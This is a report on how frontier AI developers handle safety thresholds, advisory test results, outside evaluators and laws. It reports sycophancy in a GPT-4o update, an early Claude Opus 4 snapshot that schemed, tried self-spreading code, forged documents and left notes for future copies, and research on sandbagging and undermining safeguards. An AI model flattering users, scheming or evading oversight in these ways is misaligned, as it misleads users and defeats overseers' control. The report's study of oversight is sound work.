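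The policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which means one that crosses the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that its risks are contained. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

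Neither rule applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak protections, which is the situation Anthropic says it worries about. The first rule will probably rarely apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

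Anthropic can also choose to pause when no rule in its policy requires it, and it has done so. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The company will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable. Unlike the thresholds, the wait does not depend on how anyone interprets a test, although someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier.

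### How Anthropic decides that a model has crossed a threshold

The automated-research threshold shows how much judgement these decisions can involve. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace, and it is plausible both that automated research explains much of the doubling and that progress will keep accelerating.

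Twice the pace means two years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold depends on the overall pace of research, including anything that slows it down. For example, if a chip shortage halved the normal pace and AI tools then doubled it, progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but the threshold would not be met because the overall pace would be unchanged. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

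*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Under the policy, meeting it does not trigger a pause. Anthropic's plan for this level includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, regular alignment assessments (which look for harmful goals or behaviour in a model), and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

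Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any resulting plans. The company then informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The policy requires no approval beyond the two executives' unless Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. In that case, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

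Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, so staff may already be using the model when the analysis comes out.

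Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would prompt more evaluation instead of automatically triggering stronger protections. After finishing one full assessment three days late, it also extended the interval between assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. A software team can have an equally good reason to relax a failing check, but the relaxed check is still less likely to stop a release.

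Other changes added scrutiny of Risk Reports. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose when it redacts one.

Even before Anthropic rewrote its policy, not every threshold required a pause. Anthropic (2026) explained in February 2026 that if a model crossed an earlier research threshold, the company would have to write a case identifying the main risks of misaligned goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

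### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

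OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time in 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI was pausing some work and slowing the model's development. The threshold therefore slowed development before OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, but OpenAI still planned a release.

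OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or an appointee makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

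OpenAI also studies several "Research Categories" that have no threshold. They include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test, and models that undermine their safeguards or copy themselves without permission. OpenAI develops tests for these risks, but the results do not require any particular action. If a model undermined its safeguards in a test, that would not trigger any rule, but the result might help OpenAI's leaders judge whether the safeguards against another risk would work.

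Under its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High for persuasion after safeguards. The 2025 version removed the category and its threshold because OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In his critical commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing, since the old Critical level described content "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. He accepts that society as a whole has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but thinks OpenAI should still track them.

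Part of the subject returned a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers singles out the same four risks. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. In August, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

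### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one, staff have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, which a company governance body reviews. For some AI research levels, the review also covers large-scale internal use. Because the governance body can reject the case before the model's release, its review is closer to a required approval on GitHub than Anthropic's reports are. However, the reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model.

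In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

### Measurements without a threshold

The thresholds cover a small part of what developers measure. A typical system card also reports how often the model gives harmful answers, invents facts, shows political bias, obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or cheats on a task. Another common measure is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. No score on these tests triggers an action under the three frameworks, although OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking.

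Alignment assessments are a partial exception, because Anthropic uses them to judge whether its sabotage threshold has been reached. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August assessment is one of several grounds for the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". But no cutoff score would defeat the claim. A worse result would weaken the argument, and the two executives would have to decide whether it still held.

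The same report lists some blocking controls, including classifiers and sandboxes (closed test environments) that stop an AI agent's individual actions, and reviews of code before it joins the shared code base. Like Fable 5.1's safeguards, these controls do not stop a release.

The test of influence campaigns in the Fable 5.1 system card had a threshold, although Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has none for manipulation. The threshold probably comes from one of Anthropic's separate documents on legal requirements, in which case the company added it because of the law.

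| Measurement | Threshold | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic) | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Maintain existing protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic) | Model can replace scarce experts | Extend protections to more uses, advise policymakers | The same two executives |
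| Risk of sabotage by a model (Anthropic) | Sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe is plausible | Describe the risk and monitoring in a report | The same two executives |
| Automation of AI research (Anthropic) | Model can replace the research staff, or progress doubles | Security projects, logging, outside review; delay only in two situations involving competitors | The same two executives; board and Trust if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
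| Weapons, hacking, self-improvement (OpenAI) | High | Safeguards before release | Chief executive or appointee, after advice; board can reverse |
| Weapons, hacking, self-improvement (OpenAI) | Critical | Safeguards during development; halt until they are specified | The same as for High |
| Sandbagging, undermining safeguards (OpenAI) | None | Further study | No decision required |
| Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research (Google DeepMind) | Critical capability level | Safety case before release | Company governance body |
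| Harmful answers, bias, sycophancy (all three) | None | Usually reported in the system card | Whoever approves the release |

### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators can publish criticism, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them a vote on a release. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has cut important information from the public report. The Trust must approve the reviewer, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

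Outside reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. But Anthropic can wait a week after giving the report to its board before sending it to the reviewers, and it then asks for comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore appear 37 days after the board received the report, which executives had already approved. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing the outside review first.

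In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Johnson also lists SecureBio and Accenture among the company's embedded evaluators. Anthropic should find it harder to leave out a bad result when people outside its chain of command may already have seen it.

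METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what such access can achieve. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That disagreement is useful to regulators, employees and the public, but METR published it on 5 November, almost four months later.

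In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction if it meant readers learned of a problem only after the model had launched.

### What the law adds

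The EU's AI Act is the strongest of the laws. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose AI models, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so these powers are more like rolling back a release than blocking one.

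The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to being able to stop a release. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the most serious risks acceptable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a section on making this judgement. Companies still judge their own models first, but the Commission can now check their judgement.

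California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mainly requires disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a release.

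California law could still make a company's own threshold enforceable, because a company that carried on when its published framework required a halt would be violating its legal duty to comply. But the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a promise to pause is binding only until the company withdraws it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on published safety frameworks and on incident reports due within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

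There is no equivalent federal law. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the government had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but that officials would not disclose its contents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress to go further, with a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers a system that blocks the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist, and suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is needed. Such a law would restore the kind of gate that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February and apply it to the company's competitors as well.

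## What did AI developers do when an advisory safety measurement came back bad?

In most of the public cases, the developer released the model and published an explanation. In seven of ten Gemini model cards from 2025 and 2026, Google reported that a model did worse than its predecessor on at least one of three tests for harmful content, and it released all ten models. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 although some of its own testers had doubts, then withdrew it within days. The clearest example of a change after a warning is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic trained further after an outside evaluator advised against releasing an early version.

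### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists users' reports from that week, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, is unusually frank about what the company knew beforehand.

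Before each update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and personality, ran safety evaluations, and had experienced staff talk to the model in sessions it calls "vibe checks". It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

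The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI rates answers with a mixture of signals, and this update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes, each beneficial-looking on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

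Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked fine, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. The only bad result was informal feedback from expert testers. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy.

OpenAI's decision-makers knew about these doubts and weighed them against the good scores. They launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. This differs from Knight Capital, where the warning e-mails went unread, and from most compiler warnings. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

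The user trial deserved less weight than it got because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. Meta had a similar problem when faulty data corrupted both a model's training and its test.

It is harder to say whether the testers' doubts should have been enough to stop the launch. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had found something slightly off in all of them, their doubts would have predicted very little. OpenAI did not say in its account how often they had objected before, so outsiders cannot estimate how reliable their doubts were.

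Soon after the update's release, by Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made it clear to OpenAI that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company with hundreds of millions of users can find an obvious fault in a weekend, but one that users enjoy or cannot see may last much longer.

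OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, invented facts and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the strength of testers' judgement alone if necessary, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to:

- give hands-on testing more weight
- let volunteers try some versions early
- improve its automated tests and user trials
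- check more carefully whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged any independent check. There is better evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included a sycophancy test on which the new main model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). The promise to block launches over sycophancy is harder to verify, because the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for it and the public might never learn of a launch that OpenAI held back for this reason.

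### Google's Gemini scores

Google publishes more of its bad results in a regular form. Its model cards compare each new Gemini model with an earlier one on the same kinds of automated safety test, so a reader can follow the scores over time. Six of the cards cover Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line: Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Two cover the more capable Pro line, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), and two cover the smallest line, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026).

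The plus and minus signs are easy to misread because a plus is good on the test of tone but bad on the three harm tests, where it means that the new model broke Google's content rules more often. Google DeepMind explained this in its mid-2025 cards, but the next five described the numbers as changes in "performance" and used colours to mark which were good. Anyone who copied "-10.4%" from the Gemini 3 Pro card could mistake a large improvement for a large loss. The card for Gemini 3.5 Flash describes two different colour schemes. Since July 2026, the cards have labelled each row "lower is better" or "higher is better".

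The figures are differences in percentage points, and the cards don't give the underlying rates. A figure of +4.1% could mean that a model broke the rules on 1% of test prompts and its successor on 5.1%, or that the rates were 40% and 44.1%.

The table gives the change on each harm test and the change in how often the model wrongly refused borderline but acceptable requests. A plus is also bad for wrong refusals.

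| Model and date | Compared with | Text | Several languages | Images | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash preview, Apr 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 | not given |
| 2.5 Flash general release, Jun 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | not given |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite, Jul 2025 | 2.0 Flash-Lite | +1.2 | +1.7 | −0.4 | not given |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning, Jul 2025 | 2.0 Flash-Lite | +3.7 | +1.1 | −5.6 | not given |
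| 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| 3 Flash, Dec 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite, Mar 2026 | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | −14.41 |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash, Jul 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash, Aug 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
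| 3.8 Flash, Sep 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

Of the 36 results on the three harm tests, 16 got worse, 16 got better and four did not change. Nine of the 16 that got worse did so by less than two points, and some or all of those changes could be due to chance. Google did not report the number of prompts in the cards, so readers can't check whether they are.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest regressions. The preview version scored 4.1 points worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text and 9.6 points worse on images. Whatever Google did about those results, the gaps had grown to 8.7 and 12.9 points by the time it made the model generally available.

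Google DeepMind gave several reasons for going ahead. It had trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions more closely, so the model answered some requests that older models may have wrongly refused. Staff had also read the answers that the automated tests flagged, and found that they were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". These answers mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. If many of the flags were false, violations rose less than the score suggests, but the card doesn't give the number of answers reviewed or the share that were false.

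Google also had people outside the development team run separate tests on prompts the developers did not see. On these, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as safe as its predecessor. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviewed data from these tests and made the release decisions. These tests are the best argument that the release was reasonable, although the card includes no figures from them.

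The explanation about following instructions only partly fits the numbers. Between the preview and the general release, 2.5 Flash's lead over 2.0 Flash in following instructions grew from 30.1 to 33.5 points, and violations rose too. But the next model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a rate of wrongly refusing borderline requests 10.4 points lower than 2.5 Flash's, and it also broke the rules less often on both text and images. A model can therefore be more willing to answer without committing more violations, though Google may not have known how to achieve both in 2025.

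Later explanations are less detailed. All ten cards, including the three in which no harm score got worse, contain nearly the same sentence reporting that staff found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. The sentence may be true every time, since even a better model fails some prompts that the old one passed. But because it appears whatever the result, readers cannot learn much from it about a particular regression. Only the two mid-2025 cards describe what kind of content was involved.

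Google's wording also varies with the direction of the change. When Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the rules 5.45 points less often in a test across several languages, the company said that the model "outperforms" its predecessor. Two months later, Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 points worse on the same kind of test, cancelling nearly all of the earlier gain, and Google DeepMind wrote that performance in languages other than English had "regressed slightly". Google released the model, and its card gives no cause for the change.

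### Did the Gemini scores recover?

A bad score that a company fixes in the next model is roughly like a compiler warning that somebody fixes late. The Flash line does appear to have recovered on text. Text violations rose 8.7 points in June 2025, then fell by 3.1, 3.9 and 1.35 points in the next three models, a total of 8.35. By July 2026, about 13 months after the regression, they were therefore close to their level in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The sum is only a rough guide, because Google warns that it keeps changing its tests and that scores in different cards are not directly comparable.

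The image results are harder to explain. Violations rose by 12.9 points in June 2025, fell by only 2.3 in Gemini 3 Flash, and did not change in the next four models. Taken literally, these figures would leave the Flash line 10.6 points worse on images than it was in early 2025. But if each model broke the rules on a tenth or more of the prompts, four exact ties in a row would be very unlikely, because chance alone would move the score a little. More likely, recent models score close to zero on the current image test, and the test, its grader or the version of 2.5 Flash used for comparison has changed. If so, the regression disappeared from the series, and no model card shows whether or when Google fixed it.

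Comparing each model only with the one before it hides existing problems, as a baseline of old warnings does. Wrong refusals rose in each of the last four Flash models, by 0.8, 0.25, 0.84 and 1.1 points. The model cards described refusals as low each time, but the increases add up to about three points.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can also hide a high rate of rule-breaking. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite looked good on images because it broke the rules less often than its predecessor. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved on it by 21.7 percentage points. A rate cannot fall below zero, so the 2025 model must have broken the rules on at least 21.7% of the image prompts in the newer test. Safety tests usually contain prompts written to provoke bad answers, so the rate among ordinary users was probably much lower. Still, readers of the 2025 card could not have learned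 from it that the rate was this high.

### An early warning that led to more testing

For a few dangerous abilities, Google sets an alert threshold below the critical capability level at which its safety framework requires a formal case for release. Reaching the alert threshold prompts more tests but does not stop a release. The threshold leaves a margin, so if a model stays below it, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

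Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for hacking in November 2025. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro more thoroughly, found that its hacking ability had increased, and judged that it was still below the critical level. Google also ran additional hacking tests on the Flash models released in May and July 2026.

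In August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash also reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had stayed below in February. Some experts got accurate, usable information from the model for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google judged the model to be below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. It released the model with updated safeguards against misuse in both areas.

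In these cases, Google had set an early-warning level in advance, and reaching it led to specific work. Reaching the level is less clearly linked to the safeguards than to the tests, because Google had also strengthened the same safeguards for Gemini 3.6 Flash a month earlier, before any Flash model had reached the weapons alert.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in situations where deceiving people would help the model reach a goal. According to the system card that Anthropic published in May 2025, Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing the snapshot, publicly or internally. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts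 would probably not have worked.

Anthropic did not release that snapshot. In its own tests, it had found a related fault in early versions, which followed harmful instructions in the system prompt too readily. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this, and trained the model further. It then released a later version and included Apollo's advice in the system card.

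Anthropic changed the model after receiving advice from Apollo, an outside evaluator with no power to block the release, but it is hard to tell how much the advice contributed. Anthropic had noticed much of the problem itself, and an early snapshot normally goes through more training. Apollo's published results cover only that snapshot, so the evidence that the released version was better comes from Anthropic's own tests. Those tests still found some worrying behaviour in contrived situations, though Anthropic concluded that it did not amount to a major new risk.

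Apollo's findings were probably easier to act on because they reached Anthropic while it was still training the model, just as Infer's comments reached Facebook's developers while they were still working on the code. The problem also had an identifiable cause that more training could address.

### METR and Anthropic's August report

METR's criticism of Anthropic came after the models were already in use. It concerned the company's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own research, the subject of its automated-research threshold. The sequence in 2026 was as follows:

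- In August, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering the models it had on 15 July.
- On 5 November, METR published its review of the report, which said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.
- The same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.
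- On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Outside readers can see that the two organisations disagreed about the August report but cannot check most of the data behind the disagreement.

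Anthropic's announcement came five days after METR's reviews, but that does not show that the reviews caused it. Anthropic had seen and redacted the reviews before they were published, so it could have changed its mind earlier. It could also have reached the same conclusion independently as its models improved after July, or had legal reasons to settle the question in a document for investors. Anthropic also gave different grounds from METR, which relied largely on measured progress. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

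Meeting the threshold did not require a pause, so the visible result was a published disagreement, followed by an announcement that moved the company closer to METR's view.

### What the public cases leave out

These cases can't be used to calculate how often developers act on bad safety results, because they include only results that someone published or leaked. Researchers who study Travis CI can see every build, including failures that a team later fixed, but no comparable record exists of the model versions that a developer tested and rejected.

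Outsiders can't see how many bad results a developer fixed or ignored, so the rate they calculate from its system cards can be far too high or too low. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer gets 100 bad results on candidate models in a year, fixes the problem before release in 70 cases, and releases the model anyway in the other 30. If its system cards report 25 of those 30 but only two of the 70 fixes, a reader will conclude that the developer ignored 25 of 27 bad results, or 93%, when the true figure is 30%. If the developer instead ignored 90 results and fixed ten, but published ten of the ignored results and five of the fixes, the reader would calculate 67% when the true figure is 90%.

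Model cards cover only released models, which especially limits what they show about checks that block a release. Since November 2025, all eight Gemini cards in the table have reported that the model met Google's required launch thresholds for child safety. A model that failed would normally be fixed before release or not released, so the cards would show a perfect record whether the thresholds had stopped many versions or none. Google's advisory scores look worse partly because models that do badly on them still get cards.

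Public cases of failures after release overrepresent faults that users notice and dislike. OpenAI explained its GPT-4o decision because users complained about the sycophancy. If testers had expressed the same doubts about a fault that users liked or never noticed, the company would have had much less reason to write about it.

Developers also choose which scores to publish and when. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro but not yet published its model card, despite promising governments that it would disclose its models' capabilities and risks. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that more information was forthcoming. The card it later published was six pages long, and an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune called its safety information "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments. Georgetown Law wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI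 had not disclosed which benchmarks it used to decide when to release a new version.

Google now publishes much more. For its most capable model, it released the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which covers outside testing, whether the model recognised that it was being tested and whether it deliberately underperformed. More reporting will also make more regressions visible, so a company can appear less safe as it becomes more open.

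Some records are also incomplete or can change. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released only as an experimental model. Google may update a card after publication, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash has changed at least once since the June 2025 version. Readers can see that the regression grew only because the June version showed the preview's scores beside those of the general release.

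## What would make developers act on a safety measurement that cannot block?

Publishing a bad result can be enough to get a product fixed when outsiders run the test and name the company. Three companies improved their face-analysis software within months of such a test. New York City's law on hiring software has achieved much less, because employers decide whether it covers them and publish their own results. AI developers already use some of the practices that get software warnings fixed, such as early testing and comparison with the previous model, but they rarely promise to respond to a specific bad result by a set date.

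### Three companies named in public

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the Chinese maker of Face++) guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used pictures of roughly equal numbers of men and women, and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three programs made errors most often on darker-skinned women.

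Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their paper in December 2017 and waited until February 2018 to publish the results with the companies' names. They followed a practice from computer security, where researchers warn a manufacturer about a flaw before announcing it. The New York Times covered the results.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, in percentage points.

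| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Days until new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 189 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |

The researchers could not stop anyone from selling these products, so the test was purely advisory. They also tested programs from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not covered. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and one from Kairos, a small company, misclassified 22.5%. Nobody had measured either program in 2017, so the comparison can't show how much they had improved. According to *Saving Face* (2020), Amazon released an update after the 2018 test named it, which fits the idea that naming a company gets it to act.

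The improvement may have been limited to gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested the programs. *Saving Face* found that Amazon's and Microsoft's programs treated groups most evenly on that task, and suggested that public audits may push companies to fix only the audited tasks. The US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

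Who did the measuring also mattered. After updating its program, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the researchers measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. A reader with only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* also relies on publication. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

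The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

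For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each in autumn 2023. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, published by employers, software vendors and auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

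These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

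The published ratios looked good, with only nine of the 386 in the 2024 study below 0.8. But *Null Compliance* reports that auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who had paid for an audit and chosen not to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

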